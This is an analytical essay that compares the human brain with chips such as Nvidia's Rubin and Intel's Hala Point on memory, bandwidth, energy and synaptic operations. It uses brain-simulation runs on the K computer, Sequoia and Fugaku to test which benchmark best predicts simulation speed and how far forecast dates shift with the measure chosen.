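To run a network the size of the brain, a computer needs enough memory to hold the whole network and enough bandwidth to read that memory at the required speed. Its operator also has to pay for the electricity. Memory, bandwidth and energy are therefore three more ways to compare a brain with a chip. Makers of brain-like hardware have added a fourth, the number of synaptic signals a machine can process each second.

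Nvidia's Rubin, an AI chip that Lockwood lists for release in the second half of 2026, is a convenient comparison for the brain. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Achieves 40 Million Times More Compute In 10 Years* lists 288 gigabytes of memory, a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second and a 16-bit speed of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The middle of Carlsmith's ranges for the brain is 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each receiving about 0.3 spikes a second, so roughly 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses every second.

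### Memory

The usual estimate of the brain's memory multiplies the number of synapses by the number of bits that each synapse's strength can hold. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) studied how precisely the brain sets those strengths. In the rat hippocampus, a region that helps form memories, an axon sometimes makes two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses have the same history of signals sent and received, so their strengths should match if the brain sets them precisely. The researchers measured each synapse's spine head, the small bulge on the receiving side, because stronger synapses have bigger ones.

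In 17 such pairs, the variation within a pair was typically about 8% of the average size, while spine heads in general varied 60-fold. With that much variation, one size has to be about 17% larger than the next for an observer to tell them apart 69% of the time. The number of distinguishable sizes is then

log(60) / log(1.17) ≈ 26

and log₂(26) is 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The small sample is a bigger worry, since it came from one brain region in three rats.

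At 4.7 bits each, 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses hold about 176 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 610 Rubins. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates about 50 terabytes, using 10¹⁴ synapses at 5 bits each.

Those totals cover only the strengths. A program must also store which neuron each synapse leads to. If it splits the network across many chips, four bytes are enough to identify any neuron on one chip. Adding a byte for the strength makes five bytes per synapse, which raises the total to 1.5 petabytes, or 5,200 Rubins. Real programs have used more. By the figures in *AHaH Computing*, an IBM simulation with 10 trillion synapses took 144 terabytes, or about 14 bytes per synapse. At that rate the brain would need 15,000 Rubins.

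The brain can also store information in its wiring, so the addresses aren't just overhead. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* explains that choosing one target out of *n* takes log₂(*n*) bits. If a new synapse could reach any of 10,000 neurons, the choice would carry about 13 bits, almost three times as many as its strength. But these counts are upper bounds, because a brain has to read its synapses through noisy spikes and can retrieve less than an observer who could inspect each one. Bartol and colleagues calculate that a synapse that transmits only one spike in ten needs about 1,300 spikes to average out the noise to the precision they measured, which takes about 22 minutes at one spike a second.

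The amount of storage a map of the brain needs depends on the map's purpose. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) describes one model that records only which neurons connect, a second that adds each synapse's location, and a third that also adds the synapse's dimensions.

Zheng and Meister reach a far lower figure by estimating how much a person can learn in a lifetime. They estimate that people take in at most about 10 bits a second, which over a century without sleep comes to 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. They describe this rate as that of a champion at memorising packs of cards, but their table puts that champion at 18 bits a second, which would give 7 gigabytes. The genome adds at most 0.8 gigabytes. At their total of about 5 gigabytes per person, a single Rubin could store the information for nearly 60 people.

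Zheng and Meister address the objection that experience might shape the brain without passing through conscious perception. They point to an experiment in which the visual cortex of kittens raised among vertical stripes partly rewired itself. Learning that all lines lie within 40 degrees of orientation instead of 180 takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this example doesn't show how much people store when they learn to walk or play the piano.

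A more serious problem for a forecaster is that a short description can expand into a very large amount of data. A small program generates Graph500's graphs, the largest of which take up more than a petabyte. Similarly, five gigabytes might be enough to specify a person's brain but far too little to run it.

The brain may also store memories outside its synapses. Cook (2026) notes in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* that the hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks, though memories can last much longer. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, even though metamorphosis dismantles the relevant synapses. Cook suggests that the gene-reading machinery in the cell nucleus could store memories. This is speculative, but if something like it is true, counting synapses leaves out an unknown amount of the brain's memory capacity.

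### Bandwidth

Whenever a spike arrives at a synapse, the program has to read that synapse's five bytes. In the brain, 10¹⁴ spikes arrive each second, so the program has to read 500 terabytes per second, a bandwidth that 23 Rubins could supply.

Holding the brain's synapses in memory takes over 200 times as many chips as providing the bandwidth to read them whenever a spike arrives, because the brain uses each synapse so rarely. A Rubin chip can read its entire memory in 13 milliseconds, or about 76 times a second, while the average synapse receives a spike once every three seconds.

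The count of 23 Rubins depends on how the program works. If the receiving neurons' running totals are scattered across main memory, each spike may also require fetching a 64-byte block, which raises the count to about 310. A program that reads every synapse's one-byte strength once a millisecond, even when no spike has arrived, needs 3 × 10¹⁷ bytes per second, or 14,000 Rubins. Bandwidth then becomes a tighter limit than memory.

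These figures exclude traffic between chips. Rubin's links to other chips carry 3.6 terabytes per second, a sixth of its memory bandwidth. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) found that adding chips to store more synapses also increased the traffic between chips.

### Energy

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). The usual estimate of its power use is 20 watts, which *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* repeats, though *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* puts it at 12. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin* lists 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts for the chip, about as much as 100 brains at 20 watts each. The supercomputer Frontier uses 21 megawatts, about as much as a million brains.

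A small lamp can run on the brain's 20 watts, so a power comparison is useful only when it includes some measure of work. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it delivers 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per watt. A two-kilowatt Rubin at its listed 16-bit speed delivers 2 × 10¹², which makes the brain 25 times as efficient. But at the low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, 10¹³ FLOP/s, the chip is four times as efficient as the brain, and at the high end, 10¹⁷, the brain is 2,500 times as efficient as the chip.

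William Levy and Victoria Calvert asked how much of the brain's power goes into computing. They started with a formula for the information a neuron computes per joule, which has a maximum at a certain number of synapses. To find that maximum, they needed separate figures for the energy used by computation and by communication. They counted combining a neuron's inputs and determining when it fires as computation, and sending spikes along axons and releasing chemicals at synapses as communication.

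Levy and Calvert titled an early version of their study *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020). A later version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation in the cortex at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. The brain's other 16 or so watts include heat lost when cells convert glucose into ATP, the molecule that powers them, and energy used for maintenance and by regions outside the cortex. A journal published the study in 2021.

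Levy and Calvert also used their energy estimates to predict how many synaptic transmissions it takes to make a neuron fire. Two calculations gave similar answers, 2,500 and 2,000, which lends the estimates some support. They also found that a neuron's computing is about 10⁸ times less efficient than the best possible, so even the 0.1 watts is far more than the physical minimum.

Chips also use far more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1.3 nanojoules for fetching them from memory, roughly 64,000 times as much. Forecasters should compare arithmetic circuits alone with the 0.1 watts the brain uses for computation, and whole machines with the brain's total of 20 watts. The choice between the two brain figures changes the chip-to-brain ratio 200-fold.

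### Synaptic operations

Neuromorphic machines imitate networks of spiking neurons in their hardware. Their makers often quote speed in synaptic operations per second, where one operation means processing one signal at one synapse. The brain performs about 10¹⁴ of these operations a second, one for each spike that arrives at a synapse.

Makers of neuromorphic computers don't all count the same operations. SpiNNaker, which the University of Manchester switched on at full size in 2018, simulates neurons in software on a million small processors. The university advertised more than 200 trillion "actions" per second, which is about how many instructions a million processors would execute at 200 million cycles a second. A program needs several instructions to handle one spike at one synapse. SpiNNaker's designers aimed to simulate a billion neurons in real time, about 1% of the brain's total.

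Intel says its Hala Point system, built from 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips, can process over 380 trillion 8-bit synapses per second. That is almost four times the brain's rate, but the machine is much smaller than a brain in other ways:

| What one counts | Hala Point | Brain | Hala Points per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1.15 × 10⁹ | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 75 |
| Synapses | 1.28 × 10¹¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 2,300 |
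| Synaptic operations per second | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 0.26 |

Hala Point reaches its high rate of synaptic operations by using each synapse about 3,000 times a second, some 9,000 times as often as the brain does. All About Industries' *Hala Point* quotes the machine's designers, who compared its neuron capacity to that of an owl's brain or a capuchin monkey's cortex but said they didn't intend it for modelling brains. Its chips exchange only 5 terabytes of data per second, compared with 16 petabytes per second of memory bandwidth inside them, so the machine suits networks whose connections mostly stay on one chip.

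Neuromorphic hardware narrows the energy gap between computers and the brain. At its maximum power of 2,600 watts, Hala Point uses about 7 picojoules per synaptic operation. The brain's 20 watts, divided among 10¹⁴ spikes per second, come to 0.2 picojoules per spike. By this count, the brain is about 35 times as efficient as Hala Point, whereas fetching two numbers from an ordinary chip's memory takes 6,500 times as much energy as the brain uses for a spike.

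In December 2023, Western Sydney University's *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation* announced that DeepSouth would process 228 trillion synaptic signals a second, a speed it described as "rivalling the estimated rate of operations in the human brain". That rate is within Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at the brain's synapses each second. But it doesn't show how many synapses the machine can store or how detailed each model neuron is. Hala Point exceeds the same rate with less than a two-thousandth of the brain's synapses.

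The 228 trillion figure was also a target for a machine still under construction. The Decoder's *DeepSouth supercomputer to simulate neural networks on a brain scale from 2024* reported that it would use off-the-shelf FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. Data Center Dynamics' *Western Sydney University to get DeepSouth neuromorphic supercomputer in 2024* said the machine was due in April 2024 and that the university had shared little about the hardware. Manchester and Intel delivered working machines, but neither machine was designed to hold much more than 1% of the brain's neurons.

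### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister's figure of 10 bits a second measures how fast people make choices that affect the outcome of a task. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits a second. How hard the typist strikes each key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

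Tasks that need less movement give similar figures. A champion inspected a Rubik's cube for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second. Other results in the survey range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. The light-sensitive cone cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, over 100 million times the typist's rate.

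The rate depends on what one counts as a choice. For speech, *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites about 39 bits a second when researchers count speech sounds and 13 when they count words. Both are closer to 10 than to a billion, so the choice of unit changes the exact figure but not the contrast with the senses.

Another objection is that the measure leaves out most of what the body does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told the *New York Times* that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate", as Zimmer (2024) reported. For conscious tasks, Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight". Paradromics, a brain-implant company with a commercial interest in high data rates, put a number on the body's movements. With 14 major joint groups, ten possible positions for each and ten samples a second, describing a person's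 posture takes

14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second

This figure is probably too high for the example because it treats every position as independent. A knee's position now largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later, just as one letter helps predict the next. Measuring more joints more finely would raise the figure again. But even at 465 bits a second, a century of posture would take up about 183 gigabytes, which still fits on one Rubin.

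Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the low rate but attributes it to what the measure counts. Someone turning a cube makes only a few decisions a second, such as which face to turn next. Carrying out each decision involves finger movements, grip, touch and constant small corrections, which add to the rate only if they change the outcome. Jiang adds that existing measurements don't rule out a faster stream of plans in the brain that never reaches behaviour.

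The larger problem for hardware forecasts is that we can infer little about the computation behind an answer from the answer's size. A chess player with 30 legal moves conveys at most five bits by choosing one, whether the player is a beginner or a grandmaster. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second to make choices of the same size. An old telephone line carries more than 10 bits a second, but that isn't evidence that it can think.

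### How many chips equal one brain?

The brain can equal thousands of chips on one measure and a tiny fraction of a chip on another because the measures describe different things. Memory depends on how many synapses exist, while bandwidth and synaptic operations depend on how often signals use them. Energy is what the whole system consumes, and the bit rate covers only the choices it finally produces. A brain with a huge number of synapses, most of them idle at any moment, can score high on memory and low on the other measures.

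A machine that simulated every synapse would need enough memory, bandwidth and arithmetic at the same time, so its size would depend on the largest of those three counts rather than their average. A machine that only had to match what people can do might need much less of all three.

The table uses figures for Rubin, except for synaptic operations, where it uses one of Hala Point's Loihi 2 chips. Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Specs Breakdown* lists 1.6 terabits per second of outside network capacity per chip, which the table uses for output.

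| Measure | One brain | One chip | Chips per brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, strengths only | 3 × 10¹⁴ × 4.7 bits = 176 TB | 0.288 TB | 176 / 0.288 ≈ 610 |
| Memory, with addresses | 3 × 10¹⁴ × 5 bytes = 1,500 TB | 0.288 TB | 1,500 / 0.288 ≈ 5,200 |
| Memory, lifetime learning and genome | 4 + 0.8 ≈ 5 GB | 288 GB | 5 / 288 ≈ 0.02 |
| Bandwidth | 10¹⁴ × 5 bytes = 500 TB/s | 22 TB/s | 500 / 22 ≈ 23 |
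| Power | 20 W | about 2,000 W | 20 / 2,000 = 0.01 |
| Synaptic operations per second | 10¹⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ / 1,152 ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ / (3.3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 300 |
| Output | 10 bits/s | 1.6 × 10¹² bits/s | 10 / (1.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹² |

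## Which measure predicts how fast computers run brain models?

Researchers have run models with billions of neurons on supercomputers, and some of those machines also have Linpack and Graph500 scores. The runs on these machines provide a rough test of how well each score predicts the slowdown, which is the number of seconds a machine needs to simulate one second of brain activity.

Japan's K computer, the best-documented case, scored 10,510 teraflop/s on Linpack, according to Dice Insights' *Supercomputer Launches World's Largest Neuronal-Network Simulation* (2013). That is 1.05 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly equal to one human brain by Kurzweil's 2005 figure if each of his calculations counts as one floating-point operation.

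### One simulated second on the K computer

*Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers* (Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues, 2014) describes the run, which used NEST, an open-source program for simulating networks of spiking neurons, on 82,944 processors with eight cores each. The network had 1.86 billion randomly connected neurons with 6,000 incoming synapses each, or 11.1 trillion synapses in all. The neurons were simple spiking models that fired about 4.5 times a second on average. Some synapses changed strength depending on when spikes arrived, which is a form of learning.

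The machine took 2,482 seconds, about 41 minutes, to simulate one second. RIKEN (2013) had announced a slightly smaller run that took 40 minutes.

The network had 2.2% of the brain's neurons and, if the brain has 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 3.7% of its synapses. If computing time grew in proportion to the number of synapses, a simulation of a whole brain would run about 67,000 times slower than real time. Part of that gap exists because each synapse in the model carried an average of 4.5 spikes a second, compared with 0.3 in the middle of Carlsmith's range for the brain. The K computer processed 2 × 10¹⁰ arriving spikes per second of computing, and the brain handles about 10¹⁴ per second, so by this count the computer was one five-thousandth as fast as a brain.

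### Where did the 41 minutes go?

NEST updates every neuron every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. Every 1.5 simulated milliseconds, the processors exchange lists of the neurons that fired, and none can continue until the lists arrive. Each core then checks whether those neurons connect to any of its own, fetches the synapses that link them, and passes on the signals.

Arithmetic took almost none of the simulation's running time. Kunkel and colleagues estimated that updating a neuron takes about ten floating-point operations, which comes to 1.9 × 10¹⁴ for all neurons over one simulated second. If each spike arriving at a synapse takes another ten, that adds 5 × 10¹⁴. At its Linpack speed, the K computer could do all these operations in about 0.065 seconds.

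Moving the lists between processors doesn't explain the delay either. In a run on the full machine, each processor sent up to 568 four-byte entries per exchange. A processor that received that many entries from every processor in each of 667 exchanges would receive 126 gigabytes in total. One of the machine's network links carries 5 gigabytes per second, so receiving the data would take 25 seconds, or 1% of the run. Waiting for the slowest processor adds an unknown amount of time.

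Checking the lists probably took much longer. Every core received every spike, 8.4 billion of them per simulated second. A neuron's 6,000 or so targets were scattered over 663,552 cores, so more than 99% of a core's checks found no target. Each core's lookup table took up about 0.6 gigabytes, far too much for the processor's fast memory. If each check needed one access to main memory, at roughly 100 nanoseconds per access, the checks alone would have taken about 840 seconds, a third of the run. Each successful check then required more accesses to fetch the synapse and update the receiving neuron.

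Kunkel and colleagues also concluded that most of the program's operations were scattered memory accesses for delivering spikes. They compared two versions of NEST on the same machine and networks. Both did the same calculations, but the newer version stored synapses more compactly and usually finished sooner.

Spreading a network over so many cores makes each core less efficient. On a single core, NEST simulated one second of a network of 11,250 such neurons in 35.5 seconds. Each core of the K computer held only 2,800 neurons, so at the same rate the computer would have needed about 9 seconds. It took 280 times as long, though the processors in the two tests may have differed.

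### What would each measure have predicted?

Dividing the work in the simulation by the machine's score gives a predicted run time. AI Impacts proposed counting each arriving spike as one traversed edge, which puts 5 × 10¹³ edges in the simulated second. The K computer scored 19,585 GTEPS around that time, so the predicted run time is 2.55 seconds.

If each arriving spike requires reading a 24-byte synapse record and a 64-byte block containing the receiving neuron's total, the spikes together require reading 4.4 × 10¹⁵ bytes from memory. A processor's memory bandwidth should be at least as high as that of one of its network links, so these reads should have taken at most 11 seconds.

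A smaller run allows a better test of bandwidth. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 vision-related areas of a macaque monkey's cortex. The model had 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses and ran 15 times slower than real time on 32 Nvidia V100 chips. Each V100 does 1.6 × 10¹³ 32-bit operations per second and reads about 10¹² bytes per second from memory. The predictions below assume that each neuron spikes ten times a second, roughly the highest rate Golosio and colleagues expect in cortical neurons, and that each update and each spike takes the same work as on the K computer.

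| Measure | K computer, predicted | Actual time ÷ predicted | Macaque model, predicted | Actual time ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 0.065 s | 38,000 | 0.0055 s | 2,700 |
| TEPS | 2.55 s | 970 | no score | – |
| Memory bandwidth | at most 11 s | at least 230 | 0.67 s | 22 |

Every prediction is too optimistic, and FLOP/s does worst by a wide margin. The table doesn't show whether TEPS or bandwidth is better. The K computer's memory was probably much faster than one network link. If so, the time predicted from bandwidth would be shorter and could be less accurate than the time predicted from TEPS. Two runs with related software are also too few to establish a general rule.

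### Different models on similar machines

The model and the program can matter more than any of these scores. *10¹⁴* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) describes a far larger network that IBM researchers ran on Sequoia, the BlueGene/Q machine that AI Impacts later used for its forecast. The network had 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, and it ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Sequoia's Graph500 score was only 21% higher than the K computer's, and its memory was about 15% larger, but it processed 20 times as many synapses per second of computing (the number of synapses divided by the slowdown).

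IBM's model was much simpler. Wong and colleagues were simulating TrueNorth, a chip design whose neurons are grouped in small modules and leave out most biological detail. They stress that the model wasn't a biologically realistic simulation of the brain.

Even results from the same program are hard to extrapolate. An earlier paper on IBM's simulator, *Compass* (2012), reported that a simulation of 16 trillion synapses ran 388 times slower than real time on a BlueGene/Q one-sixth the size of Sequoia. Scaling by the number of synapses per processor predicts a slowdown of about 550 times for the larger run, but the actual slowdown was almost three times that. A difference in firing rates might explain this, but Wong and colleagues don't give the rate.

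*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* describes the Digital Brain, a model that has 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and ran on 14,012 GPUs. Its neurons have far fewer synapses than real ones, with an average of 1,000 inputs each in the cortex and 100 in the cerebellum. The published total is 47.8 trillion synapses, but multiplying these averages by the number of neurons in each region gives only half that.

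The team ran the Digital Brain at three firing rates. It was 65 times slower than real time at 7 spikes a second, 79 times at 15, and 119 times at 30. The number of spikes rose more than fourfold, but the run time less than doubled. Extending the trend to zero spikes gives a slowdown of roughly 50 times. So at the lowest rate, most of the time seems to go to work that the machine repeats at every step however few neurons fire, such as updating neurons and synchronizing GPUs. A prediction from TEPS omits this work because it counts only spikes. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), another paper on the project, attributes the bottleneck to memory access, communication and memory size rather than computation.

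Arithmetic may matter more when each neuron is modeled in more detail. In 2025, researchers used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses (Dueweke, 2025). The model tracks the voltage and flows of ions in many compartments of each neuron, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations is changing how we*. It ran about 32 times slower than real time, according to a second-hand account in Liarokapis's *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

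The macaque model had nearly as many synapses and ran about twice as fast on 32 GPUs, although Fugaku's Linpack score is more than 800 times the GPUs' combined 32-bit peak. The extra detail in the model run on Fugaku probably accounts for much of this difference. Golosio and colleagues say that communicating spikes is the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons, whereas detailed models require the computer to solve many equations for each cell. The best measure may therefore depend on how detailed the simulation needs to be.

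| Model | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's TrueNorth network | Sequoia | 5.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | highly simplified | 1,542 |
| Random network in NEST | K computer | 1.9 × 10⁹ | 1.1 × 10¹³ | simple spiking | 2,482 |
| Digital Brain | 14,012 GPUs | 8.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10¹³ | simple spiking | 65 to 119 |
| Macaque visual areas | 32 GPUs | 4.1 × 10⁶ | 2.4 × 10¹⁰ | simple spiking | 15 |
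| Mouse cortex | Fugaku | almost 10⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | many compartments | about 32 |

### Memory limits the size of the network

Kunkel and colleagues filled the K computer's memory with a simulated network and found that storing synapses, not computing, limited how many neurons each core could hold. Their network used about 96 bytes per synapse, so the brain's 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses would have needed 27 times the K computer's memory. IBM's simpler network used at most 11 bytes per synapse on Sequoia.

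The number of neurons is a poor guide to how much memory a model needs. In *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020) fitted 68 billion neurons on the machine, 37 times as many as Kunkel and colleagues. They could probably fit more because most cerebellar neurons have few synapses.

Europe's JUPITER supercomputer scores 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on Linpack, according to RIKEN's *FugakuNEXT 11th ApplicationSeminar* (2025). That is 95 times the K computer's score. Golosio and colleagues project that JUPITER could hold a network of 20 billion neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, roughly as many as the human cortex has. That is only nine times as many synapses as the K computer held. The largest network they ran had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, and it used 1,024 GPUs of another machine.

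### Are these simulations a fair test?

A defender of Kurzweil can reply that simulating neurons is harder than matching what a brain does. His figure of 10¹⁶ was for reproducing the functions of brain regions, and the K computer's network had no useful function to reproduce. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that 10¹⁶ is too low. The IBM run gives this reply some support because its less biologically realistic model processed synapses much faster on a similar machine.

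But the reply doesn't make FLOP/s a good predictor of simulation speed. Kurzweil estimated that a brain simulation that includes individual neurons and their parts would need 10¹⁹ calculations per second. By that estimate, a network with 3.7% of the brain's synapses would run about 35 times slower than real time on the K computer. The actual slowdown was 70 times greater, even though the model's neurons and synapses were much simpler than the ones he had in mind.

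Another reply, supported by good evidence, is that poorly optimized programs understate what the hardware can do. On the same 196,608 cores, the newer version of NEST could hold five times as many neurons as the older one. According to *Constructive community race* (2025), competition to run a shared model of a small piece of cortex later pushed NEST's developers to make parallel threads wait for one another less often. Sending every spike to every core was also a design choice, and a program that kept neighbouring neurons together could avoid much of that traffic.

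If better software had let every core of the K computer match the rate of the single-core test, the slowdown would have been about 9 instead of 2,482. The prediction from TEPS would then have been too optimistic by a factor of 3.5, but the one from FLOP/s would still have been off by a factor of about 140.

Computer makers can now also test brain simulation directly. EBRAINS's *NEST in the New SPEC Benchmark Suite* announced that the SPEC CPU 2026 benchmark includes code from NEST. A test on one computer can measure how quickly that computer updates neurons and fetches synapses, but not how much speed a large machine loses when it spreads a network over thousands of processors.

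## How far do forecasts move when only the measure changes?

The supercomputer Fugaku has a score on each of the main benchmark lists, so comparing it with the brain shows how much the result changes when only the measure changes. In June 2026, TOP500 ranked it ninth on HPL, third on HPCG and tenth on HPL-MxP. According to a summary by Japan's science ministry, it ranked third on Graph500 in the same month.

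### One machine in each measure

The table shows Fugaku's scores divided by an estimate for the brain. The estimate is Kurzweil's 2005 figure of 10¹⁶ for floating-point benchmarks and AI Impacts' range for TEPS. The memory row assumes the brain has 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses at five bytes each, and the machines' memory comes from the Graph500 list. The last column gives the same ratios for the American supercomputer Frontier.

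| Measure | One brain | Fugaku | Fugaku in brains | Frontier in brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit peak | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 5.37 × 10¹⁷ | 5.37 × 10¹⁷ / 10¹⁶ ≈ 54 | 206 |
| HPL | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 4.42 × 10¹⁷ | 4.42 × 10¹⁷ / 10¹⁶ ≈ 44 | 135 |
| HPCG | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 1.60 × 10¹⁶ | 1.60 × 10¹⁶ / 10¹⁶ = 1.6 | 1.4 |
| HPL-MxP | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ / 10¹⁶ = 200 | 1,140 |
| TEPS, lower brain figure | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 2.04 × 10¹⁴ | 20.4 / 1.8 ≈ 11 | 1.6 |
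| TEPS, upper brain figure | 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 2.04 × 10¹⁴ | 2.04 / 6.4 ≈ 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Memory | 1,500 TB | 4,866 TB | 4,866 / 1,500 ≈ 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Power | 20 W | 29.9 MW | 1.5 million | 1.2 million |

Using the same estimate of a brain's computing power, Fugaku equals 125 times as many brains when measured by HPL-MxP as when measured by HPCG. If computing power grows tenfold every four years, that difference moves a forecast by 8.4 years. Which of the two machines is faster also depends on the measure.

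*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the world's total computing power, also uses 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per brain, which it calls a deliberately rough yardstick. It gives the range in the literature as 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, which would make Fugaku equal to between 4.4 and 442 brains on HPL. If that narrow range is right, the choice of benchmark matters about as much for Fugaku as the disagreement over the brain's computing power.

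The TEPS rows also depend on the test date. Graph500 (2021) certified a score for Fugaku that was about half the one Fujitsu (2024) announced. With the 2021 score, Fugaku equals only 0.16 to 5.7 brains.

None of the rows predicts how fast Fugaku simulates actual brain tissue. It simulated a mouse cortex with 26 billion synapses about 32 times slower than real time. Measured in synapses simulated per second of computing, that is less than three millionths of a human brain. The mouse model was far more detailed than Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ requires, so the run doesn't refute his figure. But it does show that "Fugaku equals 44 brains" applies only to Fugaku's performance on Linpack.

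### One budget in each measure

A crossing date also needs a price. At the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, a dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. An Nvidia B200 would cost about $25,000 at that rate, so $1,000 buys a twenty-fifth of one. SoftBank's CHIE-4 has a little over 4,000 of these chips and has scores on three benchmarks. On HPL, $1,000 therefore buys about

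1.354 × 10¹⁷ / (4,000 × 25) ≈ 1.35 × 10¹² FLOP/s

That is 7,400 times less than 10¹⁶, a gap of 3.87 orders of magnitude. At tenfold growth every four years, closing the gap takes 3.87 × 4 ≈ 15 years from the start of 2026, so the crossing date is 2041.

CHIE-4 has no published TEPS score, so the TEPS rows below use Nvidia's record run, at 50 GTEPS per H100. The price is the same illustrative $30,000 per chip.

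| Measure | What $1,000 buys | Times too little | Date at tenfold every 4 years | Measure's own rate, years for tenfold | Date at its own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak | 8.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 114 | 2034 | 6.8 | 2040 |
| HPL-MxP | 3.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s | 300 | 2036 | 6.8 | 2043 |
| HPL | 1.35 × 10¹² FLOP/s | 7,400 | 2041 | 7.7 | 2056 |
| HPCG | 3.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 270,000 | 2048 | 9.8 | 2079 |
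| TEPS, lower brain figure | 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS | 11,000 | 2042 | 8.4 | 2060 |
| TEPS, upper brain figure | 1.7 × 10⁹ TEPS | 380,000 | 2048 | 8.4 | 2073 |

The forecast dates span 14 years if all measures improve at the same rate. Giving each measure its own rate widens the span to 39 years, because the measures on which today's chips are furthest behind also tend to improve most slowly.

Some of the separate rates are less reliable than others. The 6.8 years comes from comparing two Nvidia chips, the P100 and the GB300, at 16 bits. The 7.7 years comes from the historical trend in Linpack speed per dollar, and may be optimistic now that Nvidia has cut the 64-bit speed of its AI chips. The HPCG rate is actually the growth rate of memory bandwidth, used as a substitute, and it measures speed, not price. The TEPS rate depends on the assumed price of an H100.

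The prices also leave out most of the machine around the chips. Doubling the cost would delay every date in the fourth column by 1.2 years and those in the last column by two or three years. The choice of measure affects the dates much more.

### Sandberg and Bostrom's dates

In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, published by the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom separately forecast when $1 million would buy enough memory and enough arithmetic to emulate a human brain in real time. They made two forecasts for arithmetic, one from the trend in ordinary computers and one from the trend in supercomputers.

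| Level of detail | FLOP/s | Ordinary computers | Supercomputers | Memory needed | Date for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 | 8,000 TB | 2019 |
| Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 | 10,000 TB | 2019 |
| Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 | 1,000,000 TB | 2029 |

Simulating a brain at the level of electrophysiology rather than spiking networks takes 10,000 times as much arithmetic but only a quarter more memory. The date forecast from the memory trend therefore stays at 2019, while the dates forecast from the two arithmetic trends move 14 and 26 years later. The three forecasts for electrophysiology span 49 years, even though they assume the same brain model and budget.

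Most of the difference between the two arithmetic columns comes from the growth rate. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that arithmetic per dollar grew tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. They took the supercomputer rate from the TOP500 list, which has no prices, so that rate measures how fast the largest machines grew. Part of that growth came from adding processors, which also costs money.

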